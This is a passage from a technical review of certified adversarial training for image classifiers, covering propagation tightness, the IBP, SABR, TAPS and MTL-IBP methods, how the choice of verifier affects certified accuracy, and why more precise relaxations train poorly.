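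Given the loss, tightness should rise with the radius. At a radius of 0.00001, the IBP box is so narrow that its slack adds almost nothing to the loss, so the gradient does little to reduce it. Mao and colleagues found that networks trained with IBP at very small radii have a very low IBP loss at that radius but also a low τ. Their IBP loss is high when it is computed over a wider box. A low IBP loss after training can therefore be due to a small box alone.

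At the other end, τ = 0.98 means that the IBP box is only about 2% wider than the smallest possible one. Training that narrows the box further must therefore do so almost entirely by making the function itself vary less. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) describes the same effect in a different architecture, whose training loss includes the width of the computed output set with a weight β. At β = 0.05 and above, the computed set coincided with the outputs found by sampling, so a larger β could only make the function vary less, which lowered accuracy.

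In the three-layer network, the constraint that produces high tightness severely reduces standard accuracy. It also lowers certified accuracy at radii up to 0.005, but raises it at radii of 0.01 and above. The benchmark radius of 2/255 (about 0.008) lies between these two values, while 8/255 (about 0.031) is well within the range where the constraint raises certified accuracy. The radius at which this benefit begins may differ for a larger network or a faster verifier.

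### The size of the propagated box

The radius sweep changes the task along with the training, because a larger box is harder to certify. Mao and colleagues avoided this by training a CNN7 with SABR at a fixed ε of 2/255 and varying λ, the ratio of the propagated radius to ε. As λ fell from 1 to 0.4, τ dropped sharply to below 0.5, and both standard and certified accuracy rose. With still smaller boxes, the loss of certifiability outweighed the gain in standard accuracy.

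Networks can be verifiable with a τ well below 0.5. The SABR-trained network in *CTBENCH* used λ = 0.1 at the same radius and reached a certified accuracy of 63.61%, and the best networks in that benchmark have a τ close to zero. The verifier had 200 seconds per image in the λ sweep and 1,000 seconds in *CTBENCH*, which may explain part of the difference. The sweep shows that full IBP tightness is excessive at 2/255, but the turning point at 0.5 is specific to that set-up.

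Mao and colleagues also separated the radius of the box that IBP propagates, λε, from ε, the radius at which the network should be robust. They trained the three-layer network with three values of λ over a range of ε and plotted τ against λε. τ depended mostly on the propagated radius and little on ε itself. The same held on MNIST except at ε above 0.2, although τ was slightly higher for smaller ε at the same propagated radius. A network trained for robustness at 8/255 with a propagated radius of 0.8/255 should therefore be about as tight as one trained with plain IBP at 0.8/255.

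This is the best evidence that a network can be robust at a given radius without being as tight there as IBP would make it. It also explains why training with SABR and IBP for the same ε can produce very different networks.

Tightness and accuracy can also change while the input box keeps its size. Mao and colleagues used STAPS, which combines SABR and TAPS, and moved the cut where the attack takes over closer to the input, so that more ReLU layers came after it and fewer contributed interval bounds. Tightness fell while standard and certified accuracy rose, as in the λ sweep. The changes were smaller because STAPS with no ReLU layers after the cut is SABR, which already has a lower τ than IBP.

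### Five methods on a four-layer network

Mao and colleagues also compared five methods on the four-layer network from the COLT and IBP-R papers. COLT uses no interval bounds, and IBP-R uses them only for a light penalty. Asterisks mark accuracies that Mao and colleagues copied from other papers. The last column divides certified accuracy by standard accuracy, which gives the share of correctly classified images that the verifier also proves robust.

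| Radius | Method | τ | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Certified share of correct images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | PGD | 0.001 | 81.2% | – | – |
| 2/255 | COLT | 0.009 | 78.4%* | 60.7%* | 77% |
| 2/255 | IBP-R | 0.033 | 78.2%* | 62.0%* | 79% |
| 2/255 | SABR | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% | 76% |
| 2/255 | IBP | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% | 81% |
| 8/255 | PGD | 0.007 | 69.3% | – | – |
| 8/255 | COLT | 0.057 | 51.7%* | 26.7%* | 52% |
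| 8/255 | IBP-R | 0.124 | 51.4%* | 27.9%* | 54% |
| 8/255 | SABR | 0.950 | 48.2% | 31.2% | 65% |
| 8/255 | IBP | 0.977 | 42.2% | 31.0% | 73% |

At both radii, standard accuracy falls as τ rises. At 2/255, τ is about 90 times higher for IBP than for COLT, but the certified share (last column) is only four points higher. At 8/255, the share rises from 52% to 73%. Between SABR and IBP, the increase in this share almost exactly offsets the six-point loss in standard accuracy, so the two methods have nearly the same certified accuracy.

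The increase in SABR's τ from 0.182 to 0.950 fits the finding that τ increases with box size. If the four-layer networks used the same λ as the CNN7 of Müller and colleagues, the propagated radius grew from 0.2/255 to 5.6/255. IBP at 2/255 propagates a radius of 2/255, and its τ is between SABR's two values.

The copied accuracies weaken the comparison between the upper and lower rows at each radius because they come from other training runs and verifiers, whereas Mao and colleagues trained and certified the SABR and IBP networks themselves. De Palma and colleagues list slightly different values for COLT and IBP-R at 8/255, but the differences are too small to reverse the order, since SABR and IBP lead by more than three points.

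The order at 2/255 is less certain because it changes with the architecture. On the four-layer network, IBP-R's certified accuracy is 4.3 points higher than SABR's, but on the CNN7, Mao and colleagues report 60.87% for IBP-R and 62.84% for SABR. Unless IBP-R produces much tighter networks on the larger architecture, the method with the lower τ does worse there.

### Is any tightness needed?

COLT and IBP-R produce far lower τ than IBP, but at 2/255 their values are still about 9 and 33 times that of PGD, respectively. Mao and colleagues suggest that raising τ slightly above the PGD level may help certification. Their table has no certified accuracies for PGD, so evidence for this must come from elsewhere.

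De Palma's adversarially trained teachers were almost impossible to certify on CIFAR-10. At 8/255, the verifier certified none of the first 500 images, although the teacher withstood a strong set of attacks on 41.62% of the test set. He did not measure τ, but the results are consistent with the idea that τ must rise above the level PGD training produces before a verifier can succeed at these radii.

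On TinyImageNet at 1/255, however, the verifier proved robustness for 17.4% of the first 500 images with the teacher, which was trained adversarially with an ℓ1 penalty and no interval bounds. This is about half the 32.6% it proved with the student. *CTBENCH* reports a certified accuracy of about zero for its own PGD-trained network on this dataset, but tested only ten images. Even with a true rate of 17.4%, a verifier would fail on all ten images in a random sample about 15% of the time, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. How much tightness a network needs, if any, seems to depend on the radius and the dataset.

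### Width, depth and lost capacity

If the IBP penalty uses up capacity, a larger network should make up for some of the loss. Mao and colleagues tested this with IBP training on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. They measured the share of training images that IBP could certify, since a network with more usable capacity should fit its training data better.

Mao and colleagues first varied the depth from 3 to 13 layers. The certified share of training images peaked at 7 layers and then fell, while tightness (τ) dropped quickly up to 7 layers and rose afterwards. In a random network τ falls exponentially with depth, so IBP training has to constrain a deep network more strongly to keep its bounds usable. They conclude that beyond 7 layers the harm from this constraint outweighs the benefit of the extra layers. The results fit that explanation, but the experiment does not rule out that a deep network may also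 be harder to optimise for other reasons.

Width behaved differently. They trained versions of the CNN7 from half to 16 times its usual width. The certified share of training images kept rising, by less each time, while τ declined gradually. A smaller experiment on MNIST at a radius of 0.1, with a fully connected network of six hidden layers, shows how large the effect can be when the network starts out narrow:

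| Units per hidden layer | τ | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.871 | 85.70% | 67.71% |
| 200 | 0.857 | 88.42% | 73.77% |
| 400 | 0.803 | 90.31% | 79.89% |

The widest network has the least exact bounds and the highest certified accuracy. The same trend appears in the CNN7 experiment, even though it uses IBP for certification. IBP certification depends on the correct class's margin as well as on how exact the bounds are, and a wider network can evidently gain more from a larger margin than it loses from less exact bounds.

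Widening the CNN7, which is already large, improves test accuracy much less. Each cell in the next table gives standard accuracy, then certified accuracy.

| Benchmark | Method | Usual width | Double width |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 67.93% / 55.85% | 68.06% / 56.18% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP-R | 78.43% / 60.87% | 80.46% / 62.03% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 79.24% / 62.84% | 79.89% / 63.28% |
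| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 47.35% / 34.17% | 47.83% / 33.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SABR | 50.78% / 34.12% | 51.56% / 34.95% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 25.33% / 19.46% | 25.40% / 19.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 28.63% / 21.21% | 28.97% / 21.36% |

Mao and colleagues state that the extra width improves certified accuracy in every setting, but certified accuracy falls by 0.19 points for IBP at 8/255. Several of the gains are also small compared with the variation between training runs. In *CTBENCH*, the certified accuracy of IBP at 2/255 has a standard deviation of 0.68 points over three random seeds, about twice the gain from doubling the width.

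At 2/255, doubling the width of the IBP-trained CNN7 adds 0.13 points of standard accuracy, while switching to SABR at the usual width adds more than 11. The IBP-trained network seems to be limited less by its number of units than by the constraint that IBP training places on them, which also applies to any units added. IBP-R, which has the lightest penalty of the three methods, gains the most from extra width.

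### Tightness in a wider set of methods

In *CTBENCH*, Mao and colleagues compared τ with certified accuracy for a larger group of tuned methods, all on the CNN7. The group includes CROWN-IBP, a sound method that uses interval bounds for the hidden layers and a more precise linear relaxation for the output. The relationship between τ and certified accuracy depends on the radius. The table adds the range of certified accuracies among the six certified training methods and each method's standard deviation over three seeds.

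| Benchmark | Tightness and certified accuracy | Range of certified accuracy | Standard deviations (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Perfectly negative relation | 98.21–98.52% | 0.03–0.10 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Perfectly negative relation | 55.99–64.41% | 0.09–0.68 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | No clear relation | 93.64–93.95% | 0.05–0.21 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | No clear relation | 32.59–35.41% | 0.18–0.62 |

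At the two small radii, a method with higher certified accuracy always has lower tightness τ, and the best networks have values near zero. At the two large radii, tightness is much higher overall, networks with similar tightness can differ noticeably in certified accuracy, and the best network is not necessarily the least tight. Mao and colleagues infer that reducing regularization helps when the radius is small and can hurt when it is large.

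The result for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 is the most convincing of the four because the methods differ by more than eight points and their order stays the same when averaged over three seeds. On MNIST at 0.1, the methods span 0.31 points. STAPS is ahead of SABR in the benchmark run but behind it in the three-seed averages, so a perfect ordering of all six methods is partly luck.

The lack of a clear relation between tightness and certified accuracy at the large radii is also weak evidence that the two are unrelated. On MNIST at 0.3, the certified accuracies of all six methods lie within 0.31 points of each other. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, five lie within 0.30 points and only CROWN-IBP falls well behind. Differences of about 0.3 points are comparable to the variation between seeds, so neither tightness nor any other property could be expected to rank the methods reliably.

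### What else changes with tightness

These experiments affect τ only indirectly, through changes to training that also have other effects. A smaller SABR box reduces the penalty on slack, but it also moves the box's centre closer to the attack point and puts more weight on the adversarial part of the task. Any of these changes could explain the higher accuracies.

Comparisons between methods involve still more differences, because each method has its own tuned settings. For MNIST at 0.1, the four methods with unsound losses in *CTBENCH* trained with a share of κ = 0.3 on the ordinary loss, while IBP and CROWN-IBP trained with none. These four methods also had the four highest certified accuracies. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, SABR and STAPS trained at a radius of 3/255, while the other methods used 2/255. When Mao and colleagues changed only the weight of the ℓ1 penalty for IBP at 2/255, certified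 accuracy ranged from 54.11% to 55.99%.

Kaulen and colleagues estimated how much of the variation in accuracy each training setting accounts for. For SABR, λ was highly important on every benchmark, but so were the attack settings, such as its radius and number of steps. The training radius also had a strong influence. They conclude that the trade-off depends on complicated interactions between these settings, which makes it risky to attribute a difference between two tuned networks to tightness alone.

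Tightness (τ) and the share of active units measure different things. Switching off most units may explain a high τ in some networks, since it leaves few paths to cancel, but the MNIST results at a radius of 0.1 contradict this as a general explanation. TAPS and MTL-IBP switch off more units than IBP there, yet their τ is lower, because their certified accuracy is higher and the relation between τ and certified accuracy is perfectly negative. The paths that remain in those networks must cancel more.

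Both kinds of restriction tend to grow with the radius. On CIFAR-10, Mao and colleagues found that none of the certified training methods could keep more units active at 8/255, but adversarial training could. They suspect that units switched off early in training rarely recover, and suggest improving the warm-up phase, in which the training radius grows to its target.

The number of unstable units may matter more for verification than τ does. Mao and colleagues estimated this number for the CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255. They obtained a lower limit by sampling 50 points from the box and counting the units that switch, and an upper limit from interval bounds. The ratio of the two limits, calculated here from their figures, indicates how loose the interval bounds are inside the network.

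| Method | Unstable, from samples | Unstable, from interval bounds | Ratio | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.97% | 1.26% | 1.30 | 55.99% |
| CROWN-IBP | 1.16% | 1.69% | 1.46 | 57.11% |
| TAPS | 1.00% | 1.68% | 1.68 | 61.27% |
| SABR | 1.37% | 2.82% | 2.06 | 63.61% |
| STAPS | 1.32% | 2.64% | 2.00 | 64.21% |
| MTL-IBP | 1.53% | 3.42% | 2.24 | 64.41% |

The ratio rises with certified accuracy, except for a small reversal between SABR and STAPS. This supports the finding that the better networks have looser interval bounds, and the ratio does not rely on the local approximation of τ. But even the network trained with MTL-IBP has at most 3.42% unstable units, a small fraction of what Müller and colleagues counted in their network trained with PGD.

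A network can be easy to verify if few of its units are unstable, even when τ is close to zero. If no unit can switch within the box, the network is linear there. A verifier can then multiply the weight matrices before taking absolute values and obtain the exact output range, however many paths cancel. Each unstable unit adds a nonlinearity that may force the verifier to split the problem.

Training with interval bounds both reduces the number of unstable units and raises τ. The certified accuracy of COLT (τ = 0.009) and IBP-R (τ = 0.033) may come less from tightness than from a reduction in unstable units relative to a PGD-trained network. IBP-R directly penalises the relaxations of unstable units. Separating the two explanations would require networks with the same share of unstable units but different tightness.

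## How much the verifier used after training matters

Most of the networks with the highest certified accuracies have loose interval bounds, and IBP alone can certify few or no images for some of them. Their results depend on more precise verifiers, so part of the progress credited to unsound training losses may come from these verifiers instead. Certifying the same network with several verifiers shows how large that part is.

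### How precise verifiers recover cancellations

IBP loses precision because it discards the relations between neurons that depend on the same inputs. DeepPoly keeps some of them. For each neuron it stores a linear lower bound and a linear upper bound in terms of the previous layer, then substitutes these bounds backwards until only the inputs remain. Contributions that cancel do so during the substitution, before DeepPoly inserts the limits of the input box. Linear layers therefore cost no precision, and all the slack comes from unstable ReLUs. For one with input limits l < 0 < u, the upper bound is the line

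$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) \le \frac{u\,(x-l)}{u-l}$$

and the lower bound is either 0 or x, whichever leaves less area between the two lines.

On the interval from −1 to 1, the network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) never exceeds 1, but IBP gives an upper bound of 2. DeepPoly bounds the two units from above by (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2. When it adds these, the x terms cancel, which gives an upper bound of 1.

Linear bounds are not always tighter than IBP. For example, the difference between two copies of ReLU(s), where s lies between −2 and 2, is always zero. DeepPoly bounds the first copy from above by (s + 2)/2 and the second from below by 0 or s. Either choice gives an upper bound of 2 for the difference, the same as IBP.

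Branch and bound solves this case by splitting on the sign of each unit's input. If both inputs are positive, the difference is s − s = 0, and if both are negative, it is 0 − 0 = 0. The two mixed subcases contain only inputs with s = 0, so the difference is also zero there. Müller and colleagues use the complete verifier MN-BaB, which combines such splitting with joint constraints on several neurons in a layer. A joint constraint could encode that the two copies are equal and so prove that the difference is zero without splitting.

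Splitting alone is too slow to verify an image classifier. A CNN7 for CIFAR-10 has about 230,000 ReLUs, based on the layer sizes that De Palma and colleagues list. If 1% of them are unstable, splitting on all the unstable ones would produce 2<sup>2300</sup> subcases. A proof can therefore finish within a practical time limit only if the first relaxation is almost tight enough and a few well-chosen splits close the remaining gap.

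De Palma and colleagues' verifier follows this logic. It first tries IBP and CROWN, a linear relaxation closely related to DeepPoly. If both fail, it computes tighter bounds on the inputs to the unstable units, then splits units, starting with those whose relaxation has a large area, |l|·u. They also tried an older rule that scores a unit by |l|·u/(u − l). On an MNIST network, both rules gave a certified accuracy of 98.43%, so the choice of rule seems to matter little, at least on this easy dataset.

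### One set of networks under three verifiers

Müller and colleagues certified every network in their λ sweep with IBP, DeepPoly and MN-BaB. At λ = 1, which is IBP training, the three verifiers certify nearly the same share of images.

As λ falls, the accuracy certified with IBP drops quickly because the training loss, although computed with IBP, covers only a small part of the box to be certified. The accuracy certified with DeepPoly declines more slowly but does not benefit from the networks' higher standard accuracy. The initial rise in certified accuracy appears only with MN-BaB. Müller and colleagues suggest that the more accurate networks rely on complex interactions between neurons that only MN-BaB captures.

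The pattern was the same at both radii they tested. It was stronger in a narrower CNN7 with half as many convolutional filters and a fully connected layer of 216 hidden units instead of 512. They attribute this to narrow networks being easier to over-regularize.

The verifier therefore affects whether IBP training counts as over-regularized. The evidence for over-regularization at 2/255 was that weakening the penalty raised both standard and certified accuracy. If IBP had been the only verifier, certified accuracy would have fallen as soon as the penalty weakened, and the same networks would have appeared to show an ordinary trade-off between standard accuracy and provable robustness.

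Müller and colleagues also compared the robust losses of a network trained with IBP and one trained with SABR at λ = 0.05. They computed the losses from IBP bounds and from DeepPoly bounds, over boxes of different sizes around the unaltered images. On the full box, the SABR-trained network had a much higher IBP loss than the IBP-trained one. Using DeepPoly bounds instead considerably reduced the SABR-trained network's loss but not the IBP-trained network's.

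Both verifiers are sound, so the true worst-case loss cannot exceed the lower of the two values. A large part of the SABR-trained network's IBP loss was therefore slack in the bound. Training on the full box would have penalised that slack. Moving the boxes from the unaltered images to attack points raised the losses, but only slightly compared with the differences between training methods or verifiers.

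DeepPoly gives bounds only slightly tighter than IBP on an IBP-trained network, because training has already made the interval bounds nearly exact. A linear relaxation can also be looser than IBP at some units. For a ReLU with inputs from −1 to 2, DeepPoly uses x as the lower bound, which allows outputs down to −1, while IBP gives the correct lower limit of 0. Many verifiers therefore compute both bounds and keep the tighter one.

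### The same comparison for TAPS

TAPS, which propagates intervals up to a cut and attacks the remaining layers, gives a similar series. With no ReLU layers after the cut, it is IBP training, and each ReLU layer added after the cut removes some of the interval penalty. Mao and colleagues trained a CNN7 for CIFAR-10 with every possible cut and certified each network with IBP and with MN-BaB. They measured adversarial accuracy using PGD with 200 steps and 5 restarts, followed by MN-BaB's search for counterexamples.

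| ReLU layers after the cut | 2/255: adversarial | 2/255: MN-BaB | 2/255: IBP | 8/255: adversarial | 8/255: MN-BaB | 8/255: IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (IBP training) | 56.32% | 56.14% | 53.54% | 34.63% | 34.60% | 34.26% |
| 1 | 57.78% | 57.48% | 41.86% | 35.29% | 35.10% | 32.92% |
| 2 | 57.83% | 57.39% | 40.24% | 33.54% | 33.12% | 28.94% |
| 3 | 58.89% | 58.23% | 34.41% | 33.50% | 33.12% | 29.14% |
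| 4 | 60.38% | 59.47% | 31.88% | 34.78% | 34.35% | 29.14% |
| 5 | 63.00% | 61.56% | 24.36% | 34.33% | 33.72% | 28.83% |
| 6 | 62.73% | 61.11% | 24.90% | 35.25% | 34.44% | 29.97% |

When networks are certified with IBP, IBP training does best at both radii. With MN-BaB, the network with five layers after the cut does best at 2/255, beating IBP training by 5.4 points. MN-BaB certifies 37.2 points more than IBP on that network, but only 2.6 points more on the IBP-trained one.

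At 8/255 the verifier matters much less. MN-BaB adds between 0.3 and about 5 points, and the best TAPS network leads IBP training by only half a point. Adversarial accuracy falls almost as much as certified accuracy between one and two layers, so the drop is not a failure of the verifier. Mao and colleagues suspect that training becomes harder at two layers and that the IBP term starts to dominate the loss.

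An IBP check may reveal little about a network's provable robustness. On MNIST at a radius of 0.1, IBP certifies 4.75% of the test images when four ReLU layers follow the cut and 81.89% when six do, while MN-BaB certifies 98.03% and 98.27% of the images for the same two networks.

### Networks trained with a small share of IBP loss

De Palma and colleagues evaluated their trained networks with IBP, with the better of the CROWN and IBP bounds, and with full branch and bound. The table gives the certified accuracies for MTL-IBP, whose loss contains the IBP loss with weight α.

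| Benchmark | α | IBP | Better of CROWN and IBP | Branch and bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.01 | 96.67% | 97.17% | 98.38% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.08 | 92.45% | 92.45% | 93.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.004 | 0.00% | 51.35% | 63.24% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.5 | 34.64% | 34.64% | 35.44% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 0.01 | 0.11% | 23.65% | 26.09% |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 0.05 | 1.41% | 10.87% | 12.13% |

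On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, IBP certifies none of the 10,000 test images, although the training objective included the IBP loss throughout. Linear bounds alone bring certified accuracy to 51.35%, about four fifths of the final figure. The remaining 12 points come from tighter bounds inside the network and from branching. The CC-IBP results are almost the same, with 0.00% for IBP, 52.37% for linear bounds alone, and 63.78% once tighter bounds and branching are added.

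IBP can still be a useful verifier when α is small. The MNIST network for a radius of 0.1 has the same α as the TinyImageNet one, yet IBP certifies 96.67% of its images. MNIST is easier, and De Palma and colleagues trained that network at a radius of 0.2, twice the certified radius, which tightens the interval bounds at 0.1.

De Palma and colleagues also varied α and evaluated each network on the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Standard accuracy fell steadily as α grew. The accuracy certified with IBP mostly rose, but the accuracy certified with more precise verifiers could rise and then fall. They conclude that the best α depends on the verifier and is larger for less precise ones. The best trade-offs under branch and bound occurred where the training loss was lower than the loss computed from the faster verifiers' bounds, so these networks did not need a training loss high enough to cover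 the looseness of those bounds.

On TinyImageNet, MTL-IBP reaches 23.65% certified accuracy even without branch and bound, which is higher than the 22.16% that Mao and colleagues reported for STAPS with MN-BaB. Training must account for this improvement, since MTL-IBP was evaluated with the weaker verifier.

### Fragile or merely unproved

Standard, adversarial and certified accuracy together show how much of a low certified accuracy is due to the network and how much to the verifier. They divide the test images into four groups:

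- images that the network misclassifies without any perturbation;
- images that it classifies correctly until an attack changes the answer;
- undecided images, for which neither an attack nor a proof succeeds;
- images on which the verifier proves robustness.

The next table applies this division to CIFAR-10 at 2/255. The IBP row uses the network that Mao and colleagues trained with no layers after the cut, and the PGD row uses the figures from *CTBENCH*. The other rows come from Müller and colleagues, who ran MN-BaB on published networks and on their own.

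| Training | Misclassified | Broken by an attack | Undecided | Proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 32.73% | 10.95% | 0.18% | 56.14% |
| CROWN-IBP | 28.73% | 11.69% | 1.39% | 58.19% |
| SABR | 20.48% | 13.76% | 3.19% | 62.57% |
| COLT | 21.58% | 12.25% | 5.15% | 61.02% |
| PGD | 11.33% | 16.26% | about 72% | about 0% |

Even if every undecided image were robust, the IBP and CROWN-IBP networks would reach 56.32% and 59.58%, both below what MN-BaB has already proved for SABR.

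Verifying CROWN-IBP with MN-BaB raises its certified accuracy to 58.19%, from the 53.97% its original paper reported using much less precise bounds. The published network's standard accuracy differs slightly from the paper's, so a small part of the gain may have another cause. For IBP at 8/255, the same change of verifier raises certified accuracy only from 34.97% to 35.30%.

COLT's certified accuracy is lower than SABR's for different reasons at the two radii. At 2/255, its adversarial accuracy of 66.17% is slightly higher than SABR's 65.76%, so the two networks may be equally robust, but COLT's is harder to certify. At 8/255, COLT's adversarial accuracy is 31.81%, below the 35.25% that MN-BaB certifies for SABR, so the COLT network is less robust and no verifier could raise its certified accuracy to SABR's.

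Undecided images may be robust, or they may have a counterexample that the attacks missed. At 2/255, IBP and the attacks leave 38.6% of the test images undecided for the TAPS network with five layers after the cut. MN-BaB proves robustness for 96% of these. This suggests that when a network has had some training with interval bounds and an image withstands strong attacks, IBP usually fails to prove robustness because of the verifier.

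Müller and colleagues tested a variant of SABR that places the small box around the unaltered image instead of the attack point, with λ = 0.05 at 2/255. On the first 1,000 test images, standard accuracy rose from 80.4% to 82.5% and certified accuracy fell from 61.0% to 27.4%. They report no adversarial accuracy for this variant, so it is unclear whether the drop in certified accuracy reflects lost robustness, lost verifiability or both. Some loss of robustness seems likely, since the training no longer includes an attack.

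### Adversarially trained networks

If the verifier mattered most, one could train for accuracy and robustness alone and leave verification to branch and bound. This is attractive because, on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the PGD-trained network's accuracy under attack is about 9 percentage points higher than MTL-IBP's certified accuracy. If the network is really robust on most of the images where it withstands attacks, a perfect verifier would make interval bounds in training unnecessary.

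Existing verifiers are far from this. De Palma and colleagues note that formal guarantees for adversarially trained networks cannot be obtained in feasible time. About two thirds of the ReLUs are unstable under interval bounds, so the first relaxation is very loose and each split removes only a tiny part of the slack.

Verification gets gradually harder as the interval penalty weakens. When Mao and colleagues raised the weight w of the TAPS gradient on MNIST at a radius of 0.3, the share of undecided images grew from 0.4% at w = 5 to 3.5% at w = 15 and 11.7% at w = 20. Without the IBP term, it reached 77%.

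On TinyImageNet at 1/255, the share of undecided images rose only from zero to 0.24% as w increased to 20, and certified accuracy peaked at w = 10 instead of 5. De Palma's adversarially trained teachers were likewise easier to certify on TinyImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

When De Palma and colleagues wrote, verifiers could still prove far less robustness on larger images and networks than attacks suggested. The best network they cite for full-size ImageNet withstood attacks of radius 4/255 on 57.70% of images. The best earlier certified accuracy they found was 9.54%, for images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels and a radius of 1/255. The two figures come from different models and image sizes, so the difference reflects both weaker classification and missing proofs. But the certified figure is much lower even though its radius is a quarter as large.

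## Sound training with more precise relaxations

Training with sound relaxations more precise than IBP usually produced worse networks than training with IBP, even though verifiers prove far more with the precise relaxations. If looseness alone caused over-regularization, using these relaxations in the loss should have raised both standard and certified accuracy without giving up the guarantee. Mao and colleagues write that the failure of precise relaxations in training gave rise to the unsound methods. Whether giving up soundness was the right response depends on why the precise relaxations failed.

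### The paradox of certified training

In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) compared five sound relaxations. To rank their precision, they used each relaxation to certify one conventionally trained MNIST network on test images at 100 radii, then measured the area under the resulting curve. This score describes a relaxation on a fixed network, whereas the propagation tightness τ is a property of the network itself. They then trained a three-layer convolutional network with each relaxation and certified it with the same relaxation at a radius of 0.3.

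| Relaxation | Bounds on an unstable ReLU with input limits l and u | Precision score | Certified accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | The constants 0 and u | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | As IBP, but linear layers and stable ReLUs are exact | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | As CROWN, with l and u computed by IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | Two parallel lines of slope u/(u − l) | 3.00 | 69.8% |
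| CROWN | Upper line as in DeepZ, lower line either 0 or x | 3.36 | 70.2% |

CROWN gives the same bounds as DeepPoly, and DeepZ the same as an earlier method called CAP.

The fault seems to lie in the search for weights. hBox is strictly more precise than IBP, so with the same weights it certifies every image that IBP certifies. The highest certified accuracy possible with hBox is therefore at least as high as with IBP, yet training with hBox ended 3.1 points lower. This does not strictly prove that the optimiser failed, because training minimises a loss, and does so on different images from those used to measure certified accuracy.

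A weak verifier does not explain the gap, which remained when Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) certified every network with the complete verifier MN-BaB in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*. On MNIST at a perturbation radius of 0.3, training the very small network CNN3 with IBP gave 77.23% certified accuracy, compared with 70.55% for CROWN-IBP and 66.69% for DeepPoly.

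### How a relaxation makes the loss jump

Jovanović and colleagues attribute the failure to two properties of the loss as a function of the weights. One is discontinuity, which means an arbitrarily small change in a weight can change the loss by a fixed amount.

Their example needs only one weight, w. The input x lies between −1 and 1 and the network computes ReLU(x + w) + 1, so the ReLU's input lies between w − 1 and w + 1. CROWN chooses the lower line that leaves less area. If w is slightly negative, that line is 0, and the lower bound on the output is 1. If w is slightly positive, the line is x + w, which goes down to w − 1, and the bound is w. Altogether,

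$$l(w) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } w \le 0 \\ w & \text{if } w > 0 \end{cases}$$

so the bound drops from 1 to 0 as w passes zero, although the true minimum of the output is 1 on both sides.

Suppose training needs to raise this bound and w is 0.1. The slope there is +1, so gradient steps increase w, and the bound does not return to 1 until w reaches 1. Lowering w by 0.1 would also return the bound to 1, but the gradient does not show this. IBP gives the correct bound of 1 throughout this range. Lyu (2021) proves in *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* that CROWN can always match or improve on IBP with suitable lines, but the area rule is not guaranteed to choose them.

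hBox has jumps of a different kind. Take two identical units ReLU(x + w) and subtract one from the other, which always gives zero. While w is below 1 the units are unstable, and hBox bounds them separately, so its lower bound on the difference is −1 − w. At w = 1 both units become stable, hBox represents them exactly, and they cancel. The bound jumps from −2 to 0. IBP and DeepZ have no jumps. In DeepZ, the slope u/(u − l) approaches 1 as l rises to zero and 0 as u falls to zero, so the lines merge smoothly into those of a stable unit.

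In a real network, every ReLU can contribute such jumps. Jovanović and colleagues looked for them while training a five-layer MNIST network by computing the loss at 500 points along the gradient direction. With hBox, jumps were common early, when many units were changing between stable and unstable, and became rarer as the units settled. With CROWN, there were more jumps later because more units remained unstable.

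### Sensitivity and smoothness

DeepZ has a continuous loss and still trains badly, which is where the other property, sensitivity, comes in. Shift the first layer's weights by a distance δ along the gradient and write the output bounds as functions of δ. With IBP and hBox these functions are piecewise linear. With DeepZ and CROWN, each unstable ReLU introduces the fraction u/(u − l), whose numerator and denominator both depend on δ. Adding up M such fractions requires a common denominator, which multiplies the degree of the polynomials by up to M, and every further layer does this again. For L layers of width M, counting ReLU layers separately, the degree can reach

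$$2 \cdot 3^{B} M^{B+1}, \qquad B = \lfloor L/2 \rfloor - 1$$

For the five-layer MNIST network, with four ReLU layers in between and M set to its largest width of 400, the formula gives an upper limit on the degree of about 1.4 trillion. Functions of high degree can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck. But the actual degree may be lower, and even a function of very high degree can be nearly linear, depending on its coefficients.

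Lee, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Better Understanding of Training Certifiably Robust Models against Adversarial Examples*, measured a related property directly. A loss is smooth if a small step in the weights changes the loss and its gradient only slightly. Linear relaxations bound each output over the box by a linear function g·x + b, whose largest value on the box is

$$g \cdot x + \epsilon \lVert g \rVert_1 + b$$

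The vector g depends on the weights, and the less smoothly it varies, the less smooth the loss can be. For IBP, g is always zero. On CIFAR-10, as the radius increased towards 8/255, CAP and CROWN-IBP began with lower losses than IBP but ended with worse verified accuracy. During this increase, their losses varied much more along the gradient direction than IBP's. Jovanović and colleagues object that the accompanying theory assumes continuity, so it cannot explain the results of discontinuous relaxations.

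### Testing the explanation

The five relaxations differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of jumps, so Jovanović and colleagues also made IBP less precise on purpose. Before each ReLU, one variant widens the interval by a constant margin ω at both ends. Another uses a margin that varies with the endpoint's value. Each time the value increases by 1/F, the margin grows from 0 to ω and then jumps back to 0. The second variant is always more precise than the first, and its average precision should hardly depend on F, while the number of jumps rises with F.

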